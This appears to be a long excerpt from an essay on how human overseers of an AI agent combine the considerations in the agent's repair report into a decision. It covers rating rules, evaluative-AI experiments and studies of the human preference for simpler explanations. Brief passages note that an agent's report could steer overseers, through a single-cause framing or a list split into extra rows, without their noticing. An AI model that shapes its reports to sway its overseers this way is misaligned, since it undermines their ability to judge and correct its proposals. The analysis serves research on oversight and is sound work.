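The overseer has to turn the considerations in the agent's report on the server into a decision, whether there are four or twelve. Most people do that by reading everything and forming an overall impression. People who hold the third view think this step is the weak one, because people judge single facts fairly well but combine them badly. They argue that the procedure for reaching a decision therefore matters more than the length of the report. Most of their evidence concerns predictions about students and patients, and much of it is decades old.

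### Impressions against formulas

An overseer who reads a report and decides is using what psychologists call the clinical method. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines this as combining data by informal reflection, sometimes with discussion. The mechanical method puts the same data through a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

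The psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by experts and by formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and found that the formulas did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that about ten years later, Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts had done better, and a colleague disputed even that one. Grove and Meehl later found that formulas did as well as experts or better in almost all of 136 comparisons.

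*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Predictions made by formula were about 10% more accurate on average than those made by human judgement. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and human judgement was in 6% to 16%. The judges' experience made no difference. People often did as well as the formula but seldom did much better, and an overseer would have to do much better to justify relying on an impression when a rule is available.

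Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

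### Why equal weights do nearly as well

Most of these formulas are linear models, which are weighted sums like the scores for the two repairs. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past cases with known outcomes. Dawes asked how well cruder weights predict. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
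|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, with Illinois students as judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, with Oregon students as judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights, with only the direction of each consideration settled in advance, beat the average judge in every row. Equal weights did better still, and beat the fitted weights in three rows out of four. (The judges' .19 in the last row comes from only 23 students.)

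One reason is that different weights mostly put cases in the same order. Suppose two considerations, X and Y, are on the same scale and unrelated to each other, and that the ideal score is 2X + Y. The correlation between the ideal score and the equal-weights score, X + Y, is the covariance of the two scores divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √(5 × 2) = 0.95

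If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.98. In a more extreme example from Dawes, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y give the larger weight to different considerations, yet their correlation is still 0.80.

Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes reports that they may need as many as 15 or 20 past cases per consideration before they beat equal weights on new cases. The study of grades had 90 students and 10 measures, or 9 students per measure. The psychiatric study, where fitted weights easily beat equal weights, had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score. An overseer reviewing an unfamiliar repair may have no past cases from which to fit weights.

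Equal weights do require a common scale, since adding an exam score in the hundreds to a grade average below 4 would be meaningless. They also do worse when considerations conflict. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the 0.95 above drops to 0.71. This could easily happen in oversight, because an agent will usually have discarded the options that are worse in every way, and the cheaper of those left tends to be slower or riskier. It is therefore worth checking whether different weights would change the decision.

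### Rating the two repairs

Dawes's best example of the method in use is a dispute over police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its preferred bullet. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what mattered, and they settled on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight them, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, which the city council accepted.

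The company with the slow server could do something similar with a standing list of eight considerations for choosing between repairs. The overseer would rate them one at a time, from −2 (strongly favours replacing the controller) to +2 (strongly favours the cable and driver).

| Consideration | Rating |
|---|---|
| Chance of curing both faults | +2 |
| Time offline | +2 |
| Protection against a later controller failure | −1 |
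| Price of parts | +1 |
| Diagnosis explains both faults | 0 |
| Backup protects existing records | 0 |
| Ease of undoing the repair | 0 |
| Warranty stays valid | 0 |

Before the fault occurred, the company set the rule for acting on the sum of the ratings. A total of +3 or more means swapping the cable and reinstalling the driver, −3 or less means replacing the controller, and anything in between means asking the agent for more information. Here the total is +4.

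The choice of weights hardly matters in this case. With weights between 1 and 5, the worst set for the cable and driver gives 5 to protection against a later failure and 1 to everything else, and even these weights produce a tie.

An overseer making one overall judgement might let the appeal of the single-cause diagnosis decide the matter. Under the rule, that diagnosis gets only one row out of eight. If the overseer wrongly rates that row −2, the total falls to +2, and the result is a request for more information instead of a new controller. Random mistakes also partly cancel out. Suppose each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, except that a +2 can't go any higher. The result would still be the cable and driver 58% of the time, a request for more information 41% of the time, and the controller about 1% of the time.

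Adding up the ratings can't make up for a missing fact, though. An overseer who had never seen the failure rates might rate the first row −2, and the total would be 0. The agent's report still has to supply the base rates, whatever procedure is used to weigh them.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes changing a different part of the procedure, the recommendation. Miller's earlier review supplied much of the case for contrastive reports, but the 2023 paper treats contrastive explanation as a form of persuasion, because such an explanation cites only reasons for the machine's choice and against the others. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend".

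Miller compares two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster, but people may like the sound of one friend and get more help from the other.

Miller calls software modelled on Prudence evaluative AI. It may narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but it doesn't have to recommend one, and the person chooses which to examine. In Miller's mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the screen highlights three of seven possible conditions. For one of them, basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. For the server, the agent would show both diagnoses. For the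 controller diagnosis, it would list "explains both faults" as evidence for and "only 1 machine in 1,000 has this problem" as evidence against.

Miller bases the design partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

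Evaluative AI still leaves the person to combine the evidence, which Dawes thinks people do badly. Taking away the recommendation should help if the recommendation distorts people's judgement, but it won't fix mistakes in how they combine the evidence.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw no prediction, only the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The researchers measured evidence by its weight, the logarithm of how many times more probable a fact is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

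People without the recommendation had a Brier score of 0.27, against 0.29 for those with it (lower is better). They sided with the AI in 53% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 74%, and took no longer. But they also disagreed with it in 24% of the cases where it was right, compared with 18%. The researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, the two groups would make equally many errors when the AI was right about 76% of the time. Above that accuracy, people with the recommendation would make fewer.

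People also followed misleading evidence. For one house in a follow-up study, the evidence pointed firmly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the actual price was high. The server would raise a related problem, because weight of evidence leaves out base rates. The controller and the cable-and-driver pair predict the two faults equally well, so the faults have zero weight in choosing between them. A screen that showed only that weight would make the two explanations look equally likely, when one is five times as likely as the other.

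*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people weigh the evidence themselves. In the experiment, 375 people estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The group that could call up evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, though differences of that size could be due to chance. The evidence group took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for the recommendation group, and only 63% opened the evidence in every round.

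*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested how much evidence people need before they say yes. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people with no AI, and they needed the least evidence when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

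An overseer who accepted proposals on less evidence would approve more bad ones. In this task it's less clear that the shift did harm, because people working alone were already very reluctant to say yes. A bare recommendation also moved their threshold only about a sixth of the way to neutral.

The wording of the overseer's task may matter as much as the display. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and most named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In trial sessions, people who were asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

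None of these experiments tested having people rate considerations and a rule add up the ratings, so the case for doing that with AI reports still depends on the older research. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two ideas. Software would treat each piece of evidence as an argument with a numerical weight and rank the hypotheses accordingly, and people could dispute the weights or add their own arguments. This position paper does not test the design on anyone.

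### Objections and replies

A rule that adds ratings gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list. Suppose the agent split "protection against a later controller failure" into three rows, for a second outage, a second visit from the technician and the age of the old part. If the overseer honestly rated each −1, the total would fall from +4 to +2 and the cable and driver would no longer pass. The choice of material also affects decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when an algorithm picked the most informative pieces of an AI's analysis than when they saw the same number of pieces chosen in other ways.

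One reply is that someone other than the agent should set the list and the weights in advance, as the policymakers and researchers did in Denver. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing what to look at. This approach works for recurring tasks like server repairs, but less well for an agent doing something new, where the best available list may be a general one covering cost, delay, reversibility and the chance of success.

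Some facts matter only in combination, like the backup and the length of the outage. Simple addition handles such facts better than one might expect. In an experiment that Dawes cites, people estimated the values of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. Although the formula for the true values only multiplied pairs of these features, the equal-weights score correlated .97 with the true values, compared with .84 for the average judge. But each feature always pushed the value in the same direction. Addition fails when one fact reverses the meaning of another, as when a new driver helps on one operating system and wipes the disks on another. A combination like that needs its own row, which someone can add only if they know about the combination.

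If nobody thought of the driver problem when writing the list, an overseer who learns of it must be able to overrule the total. But exceptions are hard to contain. Dawes had seen a diagnostic formula in use at a hospital that later dropped it because it made obvious errors, although no judge had ever done better. He points out that admitting a low-scoring student because of some special talent means rejecting a higher-scoring one whose talents nobody looked into. A company could limit the damage by letting overseers stop a repair that passes the rule but not approve one that fails it. A mistaken override would then usually only delay a repair.

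Eight ratings would probably add more than the 10 to 20 seconds that evaluative AI added in the experiments by Kornowicz and by Benk and Miller, and nobody would do them for every file an agent wants to open. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for fairly rare decisions with medium or high stakes, and the same limit seems right for rating. A minute or two of rating is worthwhile when the wrong repair takes the service offline for six hours.

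An overseer who only fills in ratings may stop feeling responsible for the result. Of the objections, this one has the least evidence on either side. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements, instead of giving people the AI's advice, improves accuracy, but this would take the person further from the decision. Kornowicz found that people working alone mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics when explaining their estimates, compared with 1.6 for people using evaluative AI, so some of the people using it may have been leaving the thinking to the AI.

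Defenders of rating can answer that an overseer who must judge eight points has more to do than one who clicks "approve". Dawes replies that a decision should serve the people it affects as well as possible, however uncomfortable the method makes the person deciding. But the quality of the decision is hard to separate from how the overseer feels about the method, because an overseer who no longer feels responsible is less likely to notice that the new driver will wipe the disks.

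## How strongly people favour fewer causes over more probable ones

The worry about short reports and the case for a rating rule both depend on the assumption that an overseer will favour the controller because it is a single cause. An overseer with only a slight preference for single causes will still settle on the cable and driver after seeing the failure rates, but those rates may not be enough if the preference is strong. Psychologists measure this preference by offering people one explanation with few causes and another with more, and varying how probable each explanation is.

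In an early experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), as Lombrozo describes it, participants learned that a woman called Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated the explanation that she was pregnant well above the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. This held for ratings of both how good and how probable the explanations were.

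Someone who cared only about probability would also have chosen pregnancy over the three separate causes. If each of the three has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Pregnancy could be 25 times rarer than any one of them and still be as probable as all three together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also collected people's probability estimates for the separate causes. In every story, multiplying those estimates made the three-cause explanation less probable than the single cause, so their participants may have had no preference for simplicity.

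### One disease or two

Lombrozo avoided this problem by making up the diseases and controlling how common they were. Each participant plays a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 aliens. One of them, Treda, has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either symptom. The participant picks the "most satisfying" explanation.

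In Experiment 1, students read this puzzle without any base rates, and 96% chose the single disease. Other students chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92% picked the more common one. So people value both simplicity and probability when only one of them distinguishes the options. Of those who chose one disease over two, 39% said it was more likely and another 39% said it was enough to explain both symptoms. Only 17% mentioned simplicity.

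In Experiment 2, students no longer had to guess at the base rates. Lombrozo gave 144 of them the number of aliens with each disease, using eight different sets of numbers and 18 students for each set. In the most lopsided set, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the last two are independent, the joint probability is:

610/750 × 620/750 = 0.67

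That makes about 504 aliens with both diseases against 50 with Tritchet's syndrome, so the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable. Even so, 39% of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome. Across all eight sets, 71% chose the single disease, although it was the more probable explanation in only one set.

In a set of 18 students, 39% is seven people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The pattern is more reliable than any one percentage, because the share of students choosing the single disease fell as that disease became less probable.

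Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result. The next page had a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and 69% of the students got it right. They were hardly more likely than the rest to have chosen the two diseases. Apparently many of them knew how to work out the joint probability but didn't think to do it when choosing an explanation.

Some students may have thought that having one disease makes another less likely, which would make the pair rarer than the multiplication suggests. In *Simplicity in Explanation*, an early report of these experiments, Lombrozo and Rutstein (2004) checked this with 20 students. Most did think so about diseases with similar symptoms, but most also thought that someone who has read one book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. They therefore rewrote the puzzle so that books "caused" aliens to know facts. When the two-cause explanation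 was one and a half times as probable, 11 of the 24 students given the disease puzzle chose the single disease, and 11 of the 24 given the book puzzle chose the single book. These results show no sign of a difference, though groups of 24 would reveal only a large one.

### A head start of about four to one

Lombrozo summarised the results of Experiment 2 with a curve. It uses odds, which here are the share of students who chose one disease divided by the share who chose two. If 67% chose one disease and 33% chose two, the odds are about 2 to 1. The probability ratio is the probability of the one-disease explanation divided by that of the two-disease explanation. The curve relates the natural logarithms of these two numbers:

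ln(odds of choosing one disease) = 1.31 + 0.80 × ln(probability ratio)

Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product:

odds of choosing one disease = 3.7 × (probability ratio)^0.80

People with no simplicity preference who chose each explanation as often as it is true would be doing what psychologists call probability matching. Their odds would equal the probability ratio, so the 3.7 and the 0.80 would both be 1. The students' 0.80 was close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, which suggests that as a group they gave the base rates roughly their proper weight. But the 3.7 was well above 1. They answered as if, before seeing any numbers, they had thought the single disease about four times as probable as the pair, which is a prior probability of about 79% for the single disease.

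At a ratio of 1 to 2, the formula gives odds of 3.7 × 0.57 = 2.1, or 68% choosing the single disease, compared with an actual figure of 67%. At 1 to 10, it gives 3.7 × 0.16 = 0.59, or 37%, compared with an actual 39%.

| Probability of one disease against two | Aliens with the one disease | Aliens with both of the others | Students who chose the one disease | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 97% |
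| 9 to 10 | 50 | 56 | 89% | 77% |
| 2 to 3 | 50 | 73 | 61% | 73% |
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 100 | 67% | 68% |
| 1 to 10 | 50 | 504 | 39% | 37% |

The fit is looser in the middle rows, as one would expect with 18 students in each. Lombrozo's 95% confidence interval for the head start runs from 2.3 to 6. The estimate also includes 17 students who seem to have misread the puzzle. They may have taken "never causes purple spots" to mean that Morad's disease prevents the spots, and all 17 chose the single disease. Without them, the head start is about 3.2 to 1.

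The four-to-one figure also may not describe how any individual thinks, because each student answered only once. A group could produce a similar curve if its members differed in how much evidence they needed before accepting two causes. But the group can't have consisted only of people who ignored the base rates and people who always chose the more probable explanation. The percentage choosing one cause would then have stayed flat once the pair became more probable, instead of falling from 89% to 39%.

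According to the curve, students would split evenly when the two-cause explanation was about five times as probable, which is the ratio in the server example. If overseers answered as these students did, about half would still blame the controller after reading all three failure rates.

### Remembering the chosen cause as common

People usually learn how common something is from experience, not from a table. In Experiment 3, Lombrozo had 108 students watch screens of aliens taking a test for each disease. They saw 75 aliens per disease, on ten screens that lasted two seconds each, and never saw a total. Overall, 63% chose the single disease, and 41% did when the pair of diseases was ten times as probable. The students gave the single disease an initial advantage of about 2 to 1, which was smaller than before.

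The students then estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair was twice as probable, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second gap alone could be due to chance, but the two conditions together make that unlikely. Students who chose the single disease didn't misjudge the other two diseases in the same way, and the gap disappeared when the single disease was about as probable as the pair or more probable.

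Lombrozo concluded that choosing an improbable explanation led students to overestimate how common its cause was. The reverse is also possible, since a student who already overestimated how common a disease was would have had a good reason to choose it. If Lombrozo is right, an overseer who accepts the controller diagnosis might come to believe that controllers fail often, and judge the next report accordingly.

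### Stating the joint probability

In the earlier experiments, students had to combine two frequencies themselves. For Experiment 4, Lombrozo used the version in which the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as the single disease. She added a short paragraph giving the number of aliens with each combination of diseases, including about 73 with both diseases in the pair. Only 17% of students then chose the single disease, compared with 61% in Experiment 2.

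Students who saw the added numbers might simply have guessed that the experiment was about probability. To test this, Lombrozo gave another group the original puzzle but asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of this group, 46% chose the single disease, compared with 17% of students who saw the joint numbers. The drop from 61% with the original question to 46% could easily be chance, and Lombrozo and Rutstein had also found 46% at this ratio when they asked for the most satisfying explanation. Within the "most likely" group, students who got the maths problem wrong were more likely to choose the single disease. Asking for the likeliest explanation may therefore help people who can do the calculation, but giving them the answer helps much more.

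An agent that reports only how common worn cables and faulty drivers are leaves out the most useful number, which is how many machines have both. Experiment 4 supports the earlier suggestion that a report should state the rival explanation's probability. The support is modest because each group had only 24 students, and they were diagnosing an imaginary alien.

### Which causes count

The causes in an explanation can be counted in more than one way, because one cause can account for another. Suppose a careless technician bent the server's cable and installed the wrong driver on the same visit. That explanation has three causes (the visit, the bent cable and the wrong driver), but only the visit is an unexplained cause, meaning one that the explanation assumes without deriving it from another. If the cable and driver went wrong separately, the explanation has two causes, both unexplained.

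Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes in total or fewer unexplained causes. In one puzzle, Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease together caused an alien's symptoms. Hummel's disease could cause both, or the alien could develop each independently. Most people (83%) preferred the explanation with all three diseases, in which only Hummel's was unexplained, to the one in which the two diseases had arisen separately.

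In another puzzle, Hummel's disease could cause Tritchet's disease, which caused the symptoms by itself. The explanation had one unexplained cause whether or not it included Hummel's disease. If people disliked causes in general, they should have preferred to leave Hummel's disease out, but 44% included it, which is close to an even split. Each group had only 18 people, but the later experiments supported the same conclusion.

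In one of those experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether the preference persists when people can see how often causes occur together. They showed 291 adults a sample of 120 aliens, with boxes under each alien marking every disease it had. For some participants, aliens that had developed the two diseases independently were twice as common as aliens that had all three. Under probability matching, 33% of these participants would have chosen the explanation that began with Hummel's disease, but 69% did. Across the different frequencies, people answered as if they gave this explanation a prior probability of 0.69, or odds of about 2.2 to 1.

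In Experiment 4, by contrast, information about joint frequencies nearly eliminated the preference. The difference may be due to how participants got the information. Lombrozo's students had the total in front of them, whereas Pacer and Lombrozo's participants saw ten aliens at a time for 3.5 seconds and never saw a total. An overseer who has watched many repairs may be more like the participants who saw the aliens, and so may still need a stated probability.

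Pacer and Lombrozo also found that choosing an explanation can distort what people remember of the evidence. They had 168 people watch the aliens, then asked some to choose an explanation before estimating the frequencies and others to estimate first. When the evidence didn't favour the explanation with one unexplained cause, people who chose it overestimated the evidence for it more if they had chosen before estimating. If misremembering had only led people to choose that explanation, the order should have made no difference.

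Agents can exploit this preference unintentionally. A report that traces the cable and driver faults to one careless visit will probably appeal to readers more than one that treats them as separate, even if the agent has no good evidence that the visit caused both. Readers may not notice why they prefer it. In the first three of Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments, between 5% and 11% of people mentioned simplicity or the number of causes when they justified their choice, and several of those were defending the explanation with more unexplained causes. Asking overseers why they approved a diagnosis is therefore unlikely to reveal a simplicity preference.

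A more serious limitation is that only 43% to 57% of the people Pacer and Lombrozo recruited passed the checks on whether they had read the instructions properly. The main results held under looser checks, but they still come from fairly careful readers. A hurried overseer might rely on simplicity more than those readers did, or might answer more erratically.

### Results that disagree

Several studies have found a much weaker preference, or none. Lagnado (1994), whose puzzle Lombrozo adapted, told people the joint probability of the two diseases. They preferred the single disease when it was more probable, rated the explanations as equally good when the probabilities were equal, and preferred the pair when that was more probable. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw all three versions. Because only the probabilities changed between versions, they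 could have guessed what the experimenter was interested in.

In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo used a real toy with a light and a fan. A blue chip set off both, a red chip set off only the light, and a green chip set off only the fan. Participants helped count the chips of each colour in a bag, and these numbers varied. The experimenter then pretended to tip the bag towards the toy by accident, the light and fan both came on, and participants said which chips they thought had fallen in.

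Young children, mostly aged four and five, preferred the single blue chip when the two explanations were equally probable, and shifted towards the red and green chips as those became more numerous. Adults did not prefer the blue chip. Of the 16 adults in each condition, 6 chose it when the explanations were equally probable, 2 when red and green were twice as probable, 3 when they were four times as probable, and 1 when they were six times as probable. In total, 12 of 64 adults chose the blue chip, whereas Lombrozo's curve would have predicted about 40.

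Part of that gap comes from how Bonawitz and Lombrozo calculated the probabilities. They counted every outcome that included the blue chip as favouring the simple explanation, even if a red or green chip fell in with it. In the supposedly equal condition, the bag held one blue, three red and three green chips. The chance that only the blue chip fell in was about 7%, while the chance of one red and one green was about 21%. An adult who took "a blue chip" to mean a blue chip alone was therefore right to prefer red and green. On that reading, Lombrozo's curve predicts about 27 blue answers, still more than twice as many as the adults gave.

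Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out which explanation was more probable and so did not need to rely on simplicity. With one blue chip and 18 each of red and green in the bag, the answer was fairly obvious. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because "What do you think fell into the toy?" is about what happened, not which explanation is most satisfying.

Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, stated the joint probability to a much larger sample of 221 Japanese students. The students played a doctor and rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely it was that patients had particular diseases. Some explanations involved one disease and others two, but the students read the same prior probability for both kinds, which was 10%, 20% or 30% depending on their group. The number of diseases made no detectable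 difference to their ratings. Whether the explanation accounted for all the symptoms mattered far more.

The researchers then gave another 211 students a short text before the same task. It defined a simpler explanation as one that uses fewer causes for a given number of events, but didn't say that simpler explanations were better. These students slightly preferred simpler explanations, and the preference was statistically significant in two of the three versions of the task. Shimojo and colleagues think the text gave students a standard they hadn't known about. It may also have suggested what the researchers were hoping to find. In either case, an agent that calls its diagnosis "the simplest explanation" could lead an overseer to consider simplicity when they otherwise would have ignored it.

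People can still prefer the simpler explanation when they are told the probabilities. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) reports two studies of the disease puzzle, each with 233 American adults and with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In the first study, which gave no probabilities, people rated the single disease about 36 points higher than the pair on a 100-point scale. The gap was nearly the same whether they rated how probable or how satisfying the explanations were. The second study gave the prior and the likelihood of each explanation, and people still favoured the single disease. The numbers weakened this preference in judgements of probability, but had little effect on how satisfying people found the single disease.

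*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* likewise found, with 544 adults, that the preference was weaker when people received matching base rates and likelihoods for the two explanations. The preference was strongest when people had to explain two separate effects, such as the slow service and the lost records.

The studies suggest that the preference is strongest when readers have to work out the joint probability themselves. It weakens, and sometimes disappears, when they can read that probability or easily see which explanation is more likely. The four-to-one estimate therefore applies to reports that give the frequency of each cause separately and leave the reader to combine them, and it is too high for reports that state the joint probability.

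### What the preference costs

A simple calculation shows how many wrong diagnoses the preference could produce. As an illustration, suppose that exactly one of the two explanations is true in each case. If the single-cause explanation has probability p, and a share s of people choose it, the share of correct answers is:

s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

When the pair is ten times as probable, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. In Experiment 2, s was 0.39, so the share correct is 0.39 × 0.09 + 0.61 × 0.91, or 59%. Always choosing the pair would be correct 91% of the time.

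| Probability of one disease against two | Chose the one disease | Correct answers | Correct if everyone chose the likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 48% | 53% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 59% | 91% |

The preference reduces accuracy only slightly when the explanations are almost equally probable, even though nearly everyone then chooses the simpler one. When the odds of the single disease were 1 to 2, the students would have done better to toss a coin. At 1 to 10, fewer of them chose the single disease, but they lost more accuracy because that choice was rarely right. Probability matching alone would have given 83% correct answers at 1 to 10, so most of the loss comes from the head start they gave the simpler explanation.

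The two explanations aren't mutually exclusive, because an alien can have all three diseases. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out in *Inside Ockham's Razor* that an explanation that cites one cause can leave open whether the others are present. In the 1-to-10 condition, about 34 of the 50 aliens with Tritchet's syndrome would also have had both other diseases. If either answer counts as correct for those aliens, the students' score rises to 63% and the best possible score to 97%, so the loss hardly changes.

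In the server example, overseers who split evenly between the two diagnoses would be right half the time, while overseers who always blamed both the cable and the driver would be right 83% of the time. But the even split comes from small groups of students at a selective American university who had nothing at stake, and engineers might do better.

The students were also choosing the "most satisfying" explanation rather than approving a repair, so the 59% and 44% are best read as estimates of how often people would believe the right diagnosis.

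The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to state the joint probability. When the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, the best possible score was 60%. Students who saw only the separate base rates would have scored 48%. Those who also saw how many aliens had both diseases would have scored 57%, which recovers about three quarters of the loss.

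## When the preference is a mistake and when it reverses

The students in Lombrozo's study made mistakes because they favoured a single disease even when the base rates they had read pointed to two. Overseers often have no base rates, and in that case the explanation with fewer causes may well be more likely to be correct. For some events, people instead prefer explanations with more causes, sometimes more than the evidence supports.

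### Why one cause is often the better bet

One cause is more probable than two when the causes are independent and similarly rare, as in the earlier case where all three server faults had a base rate of 1 in 100. If each cause has probability p, a pair has probability p², so a single cause is 1/p times as probable as the pair. An overseer who knew only that server faults are rare would be right to favor one fault over two.

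That bet also depends on both explanations fitting the evidence equally well. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash caused either by a failed landing system or by the failure of both the wings and the engine. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the single failure starts out 1,000 times as probable as the double failure. But suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash, and that the double failure always leads to smoke and a crash, while a landing-system failure does so only once in 10,000 times. The odds of a single failure against a double failure become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the double failure is now ten times as probable.

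### Why flexible hypotheses deserve a penalty

Another Bayesian argument for simple hypotheses is that a hypothesis that could explain almost any observation gains little support from explaining the one that occurred. Suppose the agent had blamed "a bug somewhere in the software", and that such a bug could produce any of 20 patterns of faults with equal probability. Slow service with lost records is one of the 20, so the likelihood is 1/20. For a failing controller the likelihood is 1, because in this example it always produces those faults. If the two problems were equally common, the controller would be 20 times as probable as the bug. This result comes from averaging over everything the bug might have done, and doesn't depend on a preference for simplicity.

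The penalty depends on how many different faults an explanation could account for, not on how many causes it includes. A software bug gets the full penalty even though it is a single cause, because it could produce many different faults. The cable and driver together get no penalty, since they always produce the faults that were observed. The agent can't use this argument to defend blaming the controller.

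Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, tested whether people apply such a penalty. They told 202 people that ten dots on a screen were like seeds from one flower, and asked which of two flower beds the flower was in. The beds were shapes, and one was more flexible, meaning it had more positions where the flower could be. A line, for example, is more flexible than a point.

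If one seed lands halfway between a point and a line one unit long, the nearest position on the line fits the seed exactly as well as the point does. The line's other positions fit worse, which lowers its average likelihood. If the seeds scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, that average is about 96% of the point's likelihood, so the point is only slightly the better answer.

Someone who ignored flexibility would have got only about 1% fewer answers right, and feedback came only after every 100 trials, so people had little chance to learn the penalty. They still penalized flexibility, but by different amounts for different features. On a scale where 0 means ignoring flexibility and 1 means applying the ideal penalty, their estimated average penalty ranged from 0.23 for a shape's size to 4.66 for its number of dimensions. People whose penalty for dimensions was furthest from the ideal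 also tended to make the most mistakes.

The researchers then asked a new group to pick the shape closest to the middle of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, and neural networks trained on it gave flexibility almost no weight. People still penalised the flexible shapes, and the average penalty ranged from 0.19 for size to 2.29 for dimensions. They seem to have applied an otherwise sensible rule to a task where it could only cause errors.

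People make the opposite error in other visual tasks. Johnson and colleagues report that in their earlier work on trend lines, people chose curves that were too complex for the data and believed that complex curves fitted more closely even when they didn't. Judging dots and curves is very different from judging server repairs, so these results don't show which error an overseer would make.

### "The controller" and "only the controller"

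"The controller is failing" can mean two things. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, take their names for the two readings from the philosopher Elliott Sober. On the agnostic reading, the controller is failing, whatever else is true. On the atheist reading, the controller is failing and the cable and driver are both fine. (An agnostic leaves the existence of God open, while an atheist denies it.)

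The choice of reading can change which explanation is more probable. The table covers a case in which three independent causes have the same base rate and each always produces its effects.

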